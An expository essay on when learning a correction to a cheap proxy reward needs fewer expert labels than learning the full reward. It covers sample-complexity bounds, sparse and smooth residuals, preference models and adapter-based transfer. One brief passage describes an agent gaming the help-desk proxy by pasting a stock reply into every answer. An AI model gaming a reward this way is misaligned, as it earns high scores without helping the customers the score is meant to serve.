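# When a learned correction to a proxy reward needs fewer labels than learning the full reward

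## Proxy rewards, expert labels and the error between them

In machine learning, a reward function numerically scores how good a piece of behaviour is, such as an answer to a question, a route for a car or a treatment plan. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to produce behaviour with a higher reward, so the system tends to learn the function's mistakes. Developers would usually prefer to use scores from experts, but experts are slow and expensive. They therefore often rely on a cheaper substitute, called a proxy reward, and also collect a few expert judgements.

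They can use those judgements to learn the whole reward without the proxy, or they can keep the proxy and learn only where it is wrong and by how much. The second approach may need fewer judgements, depending on what kind of error the proxy makes.

### A help desk with an automatic score

Consider a company that answers customers' questions in writing and wants to score every answer from 1 to 5. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) lists several automatic measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and warns that they often capture surface similarity and miss whether the dialogue is coherent. Suppose the company uses a similar rule that adds points for a greeting, for length and for words in common with a stock reply. It can run this rule on a million answers for almost nothing. It also employs a few senior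 agents who can read an answer and give it the score it deserves.

Write x for an answer. The true reward r(x) is the score the expert would give, and the company knows it only for answers that an expert has read. The proxy reward p(x) is the rule's score, available for every answer. The residual is the difference between them, g(x) = r(x) − p(x). A label is one expert judgement. Four invented answers show how the three functions fit together:

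| Answer | Proxy p | True reward r | Residual g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, polite, correct | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B: long, polite, promises a refund the company does not give | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| C: one blunt line, correct | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| D: one blunt line, wrong | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A and B have the same proxy score, as do C and D, so rescaling or shifting the proxy won't fix it. The correction has to depend on something else in the answer, in this case whether it is right.

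Real proxies partly agree with people in this way. *Substance over Style* (2025) compares ratings of 155 conversations with coaching chatbots by users, human experts and a language model. Experts and users agreed more with each other than with the model, and the model did worst on the more subjective questions. Developers use such models as raters anyway because they are much cheaper. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent.

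The designer chooses which outcome counts as the true reward. In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) uses a travel site's purchases as the true outcome and its far more plentiful clicks as the proxy. The two differ because customers click on expensive hotels that they don't book. A shop that cared only about sales could treat even a careful quality score as a proxy. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports a pilot of 14 sales conversations in which automatic quality scores were higher on average when no sale followed. This is weak evidence that the scores are a bad proxy, because human agents made all three sales and none of the ten AI conversations led to one.

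### Scores and preferences

An expert can label an answer with a number. *Testing the Testers* (2025), which evaluates platforms for testing voice AI agents, uses both pass/fail judgements and graded scales. With numerical labels, we can learn the residual by ordinary regression, fitting g to the expert's score minus p(x).

An expert can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on such rankings. To get from choices to a reward, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that the expert prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in their rewards:

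$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Now substitute r = p + g. For n comparisons in which the expert preferred a_i to b_i, the log-likelihood becomes

$$\ell(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(\underbrace{p(a_i) - p(b_i)}_{\text{known}} + g(a_i) - g(b_i)\Big)$$

The developer can compute the proxy's part before fitting starts. Statisticians call a known term like this an offset. It stays fixed, and the developer searches only for the g that makes the expert's choices most probable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) and *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) both build on this likelihood.

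Suppose the expert prefers C, the blunt correct line, to B, the polite false promise, and one point on the company's scale equals one unit inside σ. The proxy scores C 3 points below B (2 − 5 = −3), so with g = 0 the model gives the expert's choice a probability of under 5%. With the residuals from the table, g(C) − g(B) = 5, which raises the total difference to 2 and the probability to 88%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that g is higher on C than on B, but it doesn't show whether the rule underrates C or overrates B.

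Preferences leave other things open too. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. If both answers in each pair respond to the same question, the same goes for any amount that depends only on the question. A company that collected nothing but such pairs could never find out that its rule is too generous to all answers about refunds, whereas a few numerical scores would reveal it. (For choosing among answers to one question, this does not matter.)

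The offset also depends on the proxy's scale. If the proxy runs from 0 to 100, a gap of 20 points would make the model predict the expert's choice with near certainty before g is fitted, and g would have to undo that certainty before it could correct anything else. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues first rescale the proxy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

One comparison usually carries less information than one score. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of randomly drawn comparisons needed to rank K candidates per problem, which grows as K² log K. It puts the advantage of continuous scores at a factor of order K log K, though a developer can recover much of the loss by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) cites a result by Pukdee and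 colleagues that the number of comparisons needed also depends on the margin (how far apart the two items in a pair are) and on the connectivity of the comparisons (roughly, how well they link the items to one another). A claim that a method saves labels should therefore include the kind of label and how the developer picked the items.

### Counting labels

A learner's function class is the set of functions it can output. If the help desk allows only corrections that add the same number to the reward of every answer containing a refund promise, the learner has one unknown number to estimate, compared with ten if the help desk allows a separate number for each of ten types of question.

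The covering number measures the size of a class of functions. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Suppose each function is determined by unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and each number only has to be matched to within 0.1. The five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover every possibility for one unknown. Two unknowns need 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and ten need 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

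Sample complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) uses the term in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool for bounding sample complexity, and *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) applies it to software engineering problems where expert labels are scarce. By this inequality, for quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over n labels differs from the true average by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). So 185 labels are enough to measure the average error of one fixed scoring function to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

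Choosing the best of N functions takes more, because the measurement has to be good for all N of them at once. The bound on the chance of failure grows N-fold, and the sufficient number of labels becomes ln(2N/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²). With the covering numbers above in place of N:

| Unknown numbers in the class | Covering number | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 265 |
| 2 | 25 | 346 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 990 |

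The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the covering number, here by about 80 for each extra unknown. A proof of label savings therefore usually has to show that the class containing g has a smaller covering number than the class containing r. These label counts are worst-case guarantees, so a real learner may well need fewer. They also ignore a further small error from functions that fall between the chosen ones.

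The experimental counterpart is the learning curve, which plots test error against the number of labels. For example, a learner starting from scratch might have an error of 0.6 after 100 labels and 0.3 after 400. A learner that corrects the proxy might start at 0.6 with no labels, because that is the proxy's own error, and also reach 0.3 after 400. The correction then saves 100 labels if the target error is 0.6, but none if it is 0.3. An early advantage therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting saving, which is the horizontal distance between the curves at the target error.

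### What to do with a proxy

A developer who has a proxy and some labels has several options:

- Ignore the proxy and fit r from the labels alone.
- Keep the proxy fixed and add a learned correction to its output.
- Feed the proxy's value p(x) into a new model as one more input. The new model can then scale the proxy up, reverse its sign or disregard it. Cao and colleagues combine this with addition, since their correction takes the proxy's value as an input.
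- Feed the proxy's internal features into a new model. For a neural network these are the numbers in its intermediate layers. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, propose a version in which the parts trained on proxy data stay fixed and the expert labels train only a small adapter between them.
- Fine-tune the proxy, meaning start from its parameters and continue training on the expert labels, so that the proxy itself changes.

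Not every option works with every proxy. The help desk's rule has no trained layers to fine-tune, and its only internal features are a greeting check, a word count and an overlap score. Bastani describes two more options that data scientists use in practice. One is to average the proxy model with a model trained on the scarce data, and the other is to train one model on both datasets with extra weight on the scarce one.

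The options can also represent the same functions. A large enough network that receives p(x) as an input can represent p + g, and so can one that doesn't use p. With unlimited labels, all the options could learn the same function, but they differ in which functions they tend to learn when labels are few.

### The decomposition is always possible

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward r as the proxy p plus a correction g "without loss of generality". This is correct, because g = r − p exists for any p. But since the identity r = p + g always holds, it carries no information about how many labels are needed. If p is zero everywhere, g is just r. If p is a random number for each answer, g contains the same random numbers with the sign reversed, which makes it far harder to learn than r.

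In least-squares linear regression, learning a correction to the proxy gives the same predictions as learning the full reward from scratch if the proxy is a linear function of the same features. Let X be the table of features for the labelled answers, y the expert's scores, and p = Xa the proxy's scores. Fitting the full reward gives the coefficients β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Fitting the residual gives (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xa) = β̂ − a, and adding back the proxy's coefficients a gives β̂ again. The predictions therefore match on every answer, however good the proxy is, for any number of labels large enough to fit the model.

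Any saving in labels must come from an assumption about g, which the developer imposes by restricting the class of corrections or by penalising some corrections more than others. Cao and colleagues, for example, start from a penalty on the squared size of the correction, which they interpret as a Gaussian prior centred on the proxy, under which large corrections are improbable before any labels are seen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect better data efficiency when the correction lies in a lower-dimensional space than the full reward. Bastani warns that without extra structure, estimating the proxy's bias can be harder than estimating the true model directly.

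The assumption also has to make the correction g easier to learn than the true reward r. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that when a reward depends on only k of d features, the number of labels needed grows with k log(d/k) (about 46, up to a constant, for ten features out of a thousand). If the true reward is already that simple, a developer can learn it from few labels without a proxy, so the correction is worth learning instead only if it is simpler still.

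The discussion below considers three competing assumptions. The first is that the error is simpler than the reward, so a learner can search a smaller function class and needs fewer labels. The second is that the proxy's internal structure is more useful than its output, so a new model needs fewer labels if it reuses that structure than if it adds a correction to the final score. The third is that the error is in general as hard to learn as the reward, so keeping the proxy and learning g saves few labels or none.

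## The case for learning the correction: the error lies in a smaller function class

The argument for keeping the proxy is that its error may belong to a smaller function class than the full reward and so take fewer labels to learn.

Suppose the help desk describes each answer by 1,000 features, such as its length, whether it has a greeting and whether it promises a refund, and the true reward is a weighted sum of all of them. The same simplified count as before gives 5¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of weights, for which about 80,700 labels suffice. Suppose also that the company's rule already has the right weights for 990 of the features. A learner that keeps the rule has only ten weights to correct, and if it knew which ten, 990 labels would suffice. Because it doesn't know, it has to allow for about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten features from a thousand. This raises the figure to about 3,700 labels,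 which is still about a twentieth of what the full reward needs. Most of those labels are needed to find which weights are wrong, rather than how much to change them.

### Errors in a few features

Bastani develops this idea for linear rewards. Let a be the proxy's weights, β the true reward's weights and δ = β − a the residual's weights. Bastani assumes that δ is sparse, with only s of its d entries nonzero. Neither a nor β has to be sparse. In Bastani's two real datasets neither is, so a learner could not reduce the number of labels as much by ignoring the proxy and looking for a sparse reward.

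The estimator has two steps. It uses m easily collected outcomes c, such as clicks, and n expert labels y, where m is usually much larger than n.

$$\text{Step 1:}\quad \hat a=\arg\min_{a}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(c_i-a^\top x'_i\big)^2$$

$$\text{Step 2:}\quad \hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\beta^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\beta_j-\hat a_j\big|$$

Step 1 is ordinary regression on the proxy data. Step 2 fits the expert labels, but adds a penalty of λ for every unit by which a weight differs from the proxy's. When λ = 0, the proxy has no effect and step 2 is ordinary regression on the expert labels, as in the least-squares identity above. When λ is very large, step 2 leaves the proxy unchanged. Bastani chooses a value in between by testing on held-out expert labels.

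The saving in labels comes from the penalty's shape. An absolute-value penalty (the L1 penalty used in LASSO regression) grows at the same rate however far a weight has moved. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, step 2 takes the difference that ordinary regression would find for each weight, shrinks it towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if its size was below λ/2. A squared penalty, which Cao and colleagues start with, barely grows near zero, so every weight moves a little and picks up some noise.

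Suppose there are 100 such features, 400 expert labels with noise of standard deviation 1, and a proxy whose weights are all correct except one, which is off by 1. Ordinary regression estimates each of the 100 weights with an error of about 0.04 on average. With λ/2 = 0.15, three times the standard error of a weight, the penalty leaves nearly all the correct weights unchanged and moves the wrong one 0.85 closer to its true value.

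| Method | Sum of absolute errors in the weights | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full reward from 400 labels | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Proxy plus sparse correction from 400 labels | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Ordinary regression would need about 270,000 labels to match the correction by the first measure, but only 4,000 by the second. Both are large savings, but they differ by a factor of nearly 70, so the choice of measure matters. Bastani's main results use the first measure.

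So far we have assumed that the proxy's weights are known exactly. When step 1 has to estimate them, the estimate â contains noise, ν = â − a, and step 2 has to find β − â = δ − ν. Regression noise puts a small error into every weight, so this difference isn't sparse even if δ is, and the usual theory of the LASSO doesn't directly apply. Bastani handles this by using the fact that ν is small when proxy data are plentiful. With a million proxy observations in the example above, the 100 small errors add up to only about 0.08. Step 2 mostly leaves them uncorrected, because each is far below the threshold, and they carry over into the final estimate as a separate, small error.

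Bastani proves that this works in general. With noise levels σ_r for expert labels and σ_p for cheap outcomes, the expected sum of absolute errors in the weights is at most of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{s\,\sigma_r}{\sqrt n}\log(dn),\ \ \frac{s\,d\,\sigma_p}{\sqrt m}\log(dm)\right\}$$

The first term is the error the LASSO would achieve if the reward itself had only s non-zero weights, and the second comes from the noise in the proxy. Ordinary regression on the expert labels alone has an error of at least order dσ_r/√n, so it needs about d²σ_r²/ξ² expert labels to reach an error of ξ. The two-step estimator needs about s²σ_r²/ξ² times the square of a logarithm. If s stays fixed while d grows, the number of labels grows as d² for ordinary regression and as log² d for the two-step estimator, which is why Bastani describes the saving as exponential in the number of features. For Euclidean error,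 the paper's bound grows with √s instead of s, so the ratio of label counts falls from roughly d²/s² to d/s, ignoring logarithms.

Bastani also proves that the two common shortcuts, averaging the models and giving the expert labels extra weight, can't match this. Each improves on the better of the two separate models by at most a constant factor. Neither uses the fact that the error is confined to a few features.

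The features where the proxy is wrong must not closely match combinations of other features in the expert data, because it would then be unclear from the labels which features need correcting. The amount of proxy-labeled data must also grow with s²d², which is a lot when d is in the thousands. This second requirement disappears if the proxy is a known formula, like the help desk's rule, because there is nothing to estimate.

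### Sparse errors in real data

The bound is only useful if real proxies have sparse errors. Bastani tests this on the hotel clicks and bookings mentioned earlier, from the travel site Expedia. The data have over 2.2 million impressions (a hotel shown to a customer), enough to fit both models accurately and compare their weights directly. Of 15 features, only price had a notably different weight between the two models.

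Bastani then drew random samples of 10,000 impressions to imitate scarce labels, using half of each sample for testing. Bookings are scarce in these samples because they are only about a tenth as common as clicks. Averaged over 100 trials, the two-step estimator closed half the gap between the best alternative and a model trained on the full data. It identified price as a source of error in roughly 70% of the trials.

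The second test concerns diabetes. Bastani used records for 301 patients at a medium-sized healthcare provider, with records for 980 patients at two larger providers as the proxy data and about 100 features. The two-step estimator again predicted best, by a significant margin. The corrections often involved particular diagnosis codes. At the larger providers, 4.6% of patients had a recorded diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, against 0.6% at the smaller one, although diabetes was about equally common. A physician suggested that doctors at the smaller provider may not have wanted to make patients fast for the test. Obesity diagnoses also differed (5.6% against 0.9%), apparently because staff coded the charts differently, as patients' recorded body mass index did not differ significantly.

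The Expedia result is the better evidence for sparsity. Bastani could examine the difference there without assuming anything about it, whereas with 301 patients she could only estimate it using a method that favours sparse answers. But with only 15 features, the Expedia data leave little room for the saving that the theory predicts for large d. Both tests also fix the number of expert labels and compare accuracy, so they don't measure how many labels the correction saves.

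Bastani also simulated sparse and non-sparse errors, using 100 features and 150 expert labels. When the error affected about ten weights, the two-step estimator did nearly as well as one given the error in advance. When it affected all 100, the estimator did only slightly better than training on both datasets and counting the expert labels more heavily. So at least in this simulation, a developer who wrongly assumed a sparse error would have gained little, but would have done no worse than with the usual shortcuts.

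### Sparse errors learned from preferences

The same approach works when experts compare answers instead of scoring them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features:

$$P(a \succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta^\top(x_a-x_b)\big)$$

Bastani extends the two-step guarantee to logistic regression, with the same dependence on s, d and the amounts of data. The constants get worse when the model is nearly certain of the expert's choices, because each comparison then provides less information about the reward. The amount of information depends on the slope of σ, which is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and falls from 0.20 at a reward gap of 1 to 0.02 at a gap of 4.

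Yao and colleagues give sharper rates for learning from comparisons, though their result is for a sparse reward, not a sparse correction. They measure the squared error in the predicted reward gaps. When only k of the d weights are non-zero, the best achievable error after n comparisons is of order (k/n) log(d/k). For ten features out of a thousand, k log(d/k) is 10 × ln 100, which gives the earlier figure of about 46. When all the weights may be non-zero, the error is of order d/n, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1,000 units of labels instead of 46. This ratio of about 22 is almost the same as in the covering-number count at the start of this section, because log(d/k) again reflects the number of ways to choose the k features.

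These figures leave out constants, which are large. With rewards and features scaled so that no reward gap exceeds 1, the constant in Yao and colleagues' upper bound is nearly 1,300. The theorem therefore guarantees a squared error of 0.1 only after more than 600,000 comparisons. I would trust the ratio of the figures much more than either figure, but the ratio holds only if the constants are similar in the two cases.

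Yao and colleagues prove the best rate for an estimator that tries every possible set of k features, which is not feasible here. An L1 penalty gets close to that rate, with k log d (69) in place of k log(d/k) (46), provided the features are not too strongly correlated. Without that condition, Yao and colleagues prove only a slower rate, at which halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

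Suppose now that the proxy is a fixed offset and the residual depends on k features. The rate (k/n) log(d/k) probably holds for the residual too, although Yao and colleagues do not state or prove this extension of their theorem. It is plausible because the offset only shifts the number inside σ by a known amount, and their upper bound relies on σ keeping some slope over the range of possible reward gaps. With an offset, that range must also include the proxy's gaps, so the constant should grow if the proxy's scale is large, but the dependence on k, d and n should stay the same.

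The reward itself looked fairly sparse in experiments by Yao and colleagues, who trained only the 2,048 weights in the last layer of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on human preferences. The L1 penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. It kept about 4% of the weights (roughly 90) with 800 comparisons and about 7% (roughly 150) with 3,200. Since the number grew with the amount of data, the true reward probably depends on more features than the penalty kept. A correction for this model would save many labels only if it needed far fewer than about a hundred features.

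### Errors that vary slowly

In the second version of the argument, the correction is simple because it is smooth. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions* (Du, Singh and colleagues, 2016) gives a one-dimensional example. The proxy is a curve that oscillates faster and faster towards one end, and the true function is the same curve plus x. A handful of labels is too few to learn the oscillating curve, but can be enough to learn the difference between the two functions, which is a straight line.

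To make this precise, they measure smoothness by a number α between 0 and 1. A function has smoothness α if, for some constant L, any two inputs satisfy

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|^{\alpha}$$

With L = 1, moving a distance of 0.01 can change a function of smoothness 1/2 by up to 0.1, but a function of smoothness 1 by at most 0.01.

They then analyse a simple learner called kernel smoothing, which predicts the value at x by averaging the labels within some distance h, with more weight on the closer ones. This creates two kinds of error. Labels up to h away can differ from the value at x by about h^α, which contributes h^(2α) to the squared error. And in d dimensions there are only about nh^d labels within reach, so their average still has a noise variance of about 1/(nh^d). A larger h raises the first error and lowers the second. At the best h, both are of order

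$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}$$

Du and colleagues first estimate the proxy from m cheap observations, then subtract it from each expert label, smooth what is left and add the proxy back. (Their framework also covers ways of combining the two other than addition.) If the proxy has smoothness α_p and the residual α_g, the expected squared error beyond the noise in the labels is at most of order

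$$m^{-\frac{2\alpha_p}{2\alpha_p+d}}+n^{-\frac{2\alpha_g}{2\alpha_g+d}}$$

The smoothness of the true reward, α_r, doesn't appear in this bound. In the worst case, a learner that uses only the expert labels can't do better than the same expression with α_r as the smoothness.

In two dimensions, a reward of smoothness 1/2 gives an error of n^(−1/3), and a residual of smoothness close to 1 gives about n^(−1/2). Leaving out constants, the labels needed are:

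| Target squared error | Learning the full reward | Learning the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the sparse case, the ratio of label counts was about the same for every accuracy target, but here it grows from 10 to 1,000 as the developer wants more accuracy. A smooth correction is therefore most useful when the full reward takes the most labels to learn.

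The rough part of the reward still has to be learned, but from proxy data. If r has smoothness 1/2 and g is smoother, then p = r − g is as rough as r. The first term of the bound is then m^(−1/3), so estimating the proxy to within 0.01 takes about a million proxy observations. The total amount of learning hasn't fallen, but most of it now uses data that cost almost nothing. The choice of learner affects how much the proxy's noise adds to the final error. For kernel ridge regression, another standard method, the bound of Du and colleagues multiplies the proxy's error by a factor that grows with the number of expert labels.

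Two dimensions is also a favorable case. In ten dimensions, with the same smoothness values, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10²² labels for the reward and 10¹² for the residual. The residual needs far fewer labels, but still too many to collect. For text, this version of the argument helps only if the correction depends on a few numerical properties of an answer.

### When the gain is real

Du and colleagues prove only upper bounds for the correction, and these can be loose. If the proxy is a known formula, though, subtracting it from the labels leaves an ordinary regression problem with g as the unknown function. The standard lower bound then applies to g, so the n^(−1/2) rate in the example is the best possible for residuals of that smoothness.

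It is harder to say what happens when the developer has to estimate the proxy and the residual is only approximately simple. Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, settle a version of this question. They assume that the difference between the reward and the proxy is close to a polynomial of fixed degree, and write ε for the average absolute gap between the difference and that polynomial. They prove an upper and a lower bound on the best possible squared error, which match up to logarithmic factors. With α_max for the larger of the smoothness of r and that of p, both are of order

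$$\max(m,n)^{-\frac{2\alpha_{\max}}{2\alpha_{\max}+d}}+\min\!\big(\varepsilon,\,n^{-\frac{\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r+d}}\big)\,n^{-\frac{\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r+d}}+\frac1n$$

The first term is the error from learning the rough shape from the larger dataset. The last is the error from fitting the polynomial, which has a fixed number of coefficients. The middle term is the error from whatever the polynomial misses. If ε is larger than n^(−α_r/(2α_r+d)), the middle term equals the error of learning the reward from expert labels alone, and the proxy does not help. So the proxy helps if ε is well below that threshold and the proxy is either smoother than the reward or comes with many more observations. Cai and Pu prove that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

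In the two-dimensional example the threshold is n^(−1/6). If the reward and the proxy both have smoothness 1/2 and there are over a million cheap observations, the expert labels needed for a squared error of 0.01 (again leaving out constants and logarithms) are:

| ε, the part of the error that no polynomial captures | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.03 | about 730 |
| 0.05 | about 15,600 |
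| 0.1 or more | 1,000,000 |

A small departure from the assumed form can thus eliminate most of the saving. For any fixed ε above zero, the saving also ends eventually, because the threshold keeps falling as labels accumulate. With ε = 0.2, it ends after about 15,600 labels. An imperfect correction saves labels early on, but a developer who wants very high accuracy will eventually have to learn the rest of the error too.

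The omitted logarithms are large: one appears to the eighth power in the upper bound, a factor of about 50 million at 10,000 labels. The table is therefore a guide to how the requirement changes with ε, not to the number of labels needed. Cai and Pu also assume more than Du and colleagues do. They leave to future work the case where the difference is merely smoother than the reward, so their result does not confirm the comparison between a million and ten thousand labels for proxies that have to be estimated.

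The method includes a safeguard that seems useful well beyond this setting. The method first uses half of the expert labels to estimate the reward directly, with a margin of error. It then uses the other half to choose a polynomial to add to the proxy. Wherever the corrected proxy falls outside the margin, the method replaces it with the nearest edge of the margin, which limits the harm a badly wrong proxy can do. A version that picks the smoothness settings from the data reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

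Cai and Pu tested the method on wine ratings, using 4,898 white wines as the proxy data and 100 to 400 red wines as the scarce labels. With alcohol content as the only feature and a straight line as the correction, the method predicted red wine quality better than direct regression at every sample size. In a simulation, they made the proxy differ from the truth by a straight line plus a tall, narrow spike. The method clearly beat direct regression when the spike covered less than about 1.5% of the inputs, but its advantage was gone at about 2%.

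### Why a proxy's error might be simple

All of these results assume a simple error, so the case for learning the correction depends on whether real proxies have one. The main reason to expect a simple error is that people choose proxies that closely match what they want. Bastani argues that when a proxy goes wrong, the cause is often a specific mechanism that affects only some of the features, such as the price of a hotel room.

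The help desk's rule shows how this can happen with a designed proxy. In the table of four answers, the rule gives 5 points and takes off 3 if the answer is blunt. The expert also starts from 5, but takes off 1 for a blunt answer and 3 for a wrong one. The rule therefore has one wrong weight and one forgotten term, and the residual is exactly

g = 2 × (blunt) − 3 × (wrong)

Two numbers describe the correction, no matter how many other things the rule and the expert agree on. Such a correction is also easy to read, which is a practical advantage over a model that learns the whole reward. For example, Bastani suggests that a hospital could respond to the discrepancy in obesity codes by using patients' body mass index instead.

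A loophole can be just as simple. Since the rule rewards words shared with a stock reply, an agent could score well by pasting it into every answer, without helping anyone. One feature that detects pasted text, with a negative weight, would fix this.

Each of these corrections is simple only if the learner has the right features. "Blunt" is easy to compute from the length of an answer, but computing "wrong" requires working out from the text whether the answer is correct. That involves much of the difficulty of learning the reward itself, even though the formula for g has only two terms. Similarly, the error on pasted replies is as sparse as it could be if the learner has a feature for pasted text. To a learner that relies on smoothness, the same error looks like the narrow spike in Cai and Pu's simulation, where a large error on about 2% of inputs cancelled the gain.

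## The case for reusing the proxy's internal structure instead of adding to its output

A proxy can give almost every answer the wrong score even though its features capture the right distinctions between answers. Its error may then be neither sparse nor smooth, but a small change to how the features produce a score could fix it. In that case, a developer should use the expert labels to learn a small map from the proxy's features to the true reward rather than a term to add to its output.

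### A proxy with every score reversed

Suppose the help desk trains a network on a million customer ratings, but a mistake in the data reversed the scale. With scores centred on zero, the true reward is r = −p, so the residual is r − p = −2p. For a learner whose only input is the text of the answers, −2p is as complex as p, because it is a fixed multiple of p. If p has 1,000 non-zero weights, all of them are wrong. Penalising large corrections makes things worse, since the true weights are twice as far from the proxy's weights as from zero.

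If the learner also receives p(x) as an input, it only has to find the number b in r = b·p(x). One unknown requires 265 labels by the simplified count used earlier, compared with 80,700 for a thousand unknowns. If the only candidates are p and −p, a few labels are enough. When two answers differ in reward by 2, the expert prefers the better one 88% of the time, so the majority of five such comparisons gives the right sign about 98.6% of the time.

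The same reasoning applies whenever r = h(p) for some curve h. For example, the proxy's scores might be accurate up to 4, while the answers it scores above 4 are mostly padding and deserve lower scores. The residual h(p(x)) − p(x) is in general as rough as p when treated as a function of the text x, but it is a one-dimensional curve, h(t) − t, when treated as a function of the proxy's score t. Ignoring constants, the rate that Du and colleagues give for kernel smoothing implies that learning a function of smoothness 1 to a squared error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 labels in one dimension and 10¹² in ten.

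The correction takes fewer labels to learn because it depends on the proxy's value, as in Cao and colleagues' work. A learner could still use addition, fitting h(t) − t and adding it to the proxy, with the same result. If h is increasing, the proxy already ranks every answer correctly, so a developer who only wants to pick the best one needs no expert labels.

However, r = h(p) requires all answers with the same proxy score to have the same true reward, which is a strong assumption. A network computes many intermediate numbers before its score, and these may differ between answers that get the same score. Zhu and colleagues study when a learner can reuse these intermediate numbers.

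### The student doctor and the experienced doctor

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three patients. Two are students in their twenties who have morning headaches, which they may describe differently. The third is a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain. A student doctor blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers, then tells the teacher to rest, eat well and exercise. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious, and orders a blood test for the students and an ECG for the teacher.

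The student doctor is wrong about all three patients but correctly groups the two headaches together and the teacher's illness separately. One expert prescription for either headache patient is therefore enough to correct both. Pooling the two doctors' prescriptions into one dataset would waste this grouping, because the student's prescriptions far outnumber the expert's and a model trained on the pool would mostly copy the student.

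The theory is about policies, not rewards. A policy π gives each possible answer y to a question q a probability π(y|q). Developers often train a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a starting model π_ref, and the best policy for a reward r then satisfies

$$r(q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}+c(q)$$

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the starting model, and c(q) depends only on the question, so we can ignore it. Every policy therefore implies a reward, and correcting the student's policy amounts to correcting a proxy reward. We write π_p for the proxy's (student's) policy and π_r for the expert's.

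### Four conditions on the proxy

In their December 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues give four conditions under which a small adapter can turn π_p into π_r.

The shared level sets condition requires that two patients get the same distribution of advice from the expert doctor exactly when they get the same distribution from the student. Crowd workers with no medical training could easily break this by giving the same advice for morning and evening headaches, which the expert treats differently. No rule that starts from the crowd workers' advice could then recover the expert's. The opposite mismatch is harmless, because if the student gives different advice to patients whom the expert treats alike, an adapter can map both to the same advice. The proof that the adapter exists never uses this half of the condition.

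Image inclusion requires that every distribution of advice the expert gives is one the student also gives to some patient, even if it is the wrong patient. It fails if the expert orders a scan that the student never orders. Because the condition concerns whole distributions, it also fails if the expert orders a blood test with 90% probability for some patients and the student never orders it with more than 60% probability for anyone.

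The distributions must also have a finite-dimensional encoding, meaning that D numbers are enough to specify any distribution the student gives. Small changes in these numbers must produce small changes in the distribution, and vice versa. Without this condition, specifying a distribution could require a separate probability for every possible answer, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible answers of up to five words from a vocabulary of 1,000. Medical advice should need fewer numbers than general conversation, since only a small part of all possible text is valid medical advice. A service that wrote each patient a personal letter based on the details of their life would probably break the condition for any small D.

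The last condition is that the adapter is Lipschitz, which limits how fast it can change. If the student treats two patients almost identically, the expert can't treat them very differently. The condition fails in practice if, for example, the student gives two patients nearly the same dose but the expert would cut one patient's dose to a quarter because of kidney disease. A large enough Lipschitz constant L can cover any finite number of such cases, but the number of labels needed grows quickly with L.

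In slides for the 2025 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, a single inequality appears in place of both shared level sets and the Lipschitz adapter:

$$\text{dist}\big(\pi_r(\cdot|q_1),\pi_r(\cdot|q_2)\big)\le L\ \text{dist}\big(\pi_p(\cdot|q_1),\pi_p(\cdot|q_2)\big)$$

If the student treats two patients identically, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert must treat them identically too. The inequality lets the student distinguish between patients whom the expert treats identically, so it drops the unnecessary half of the original condition.

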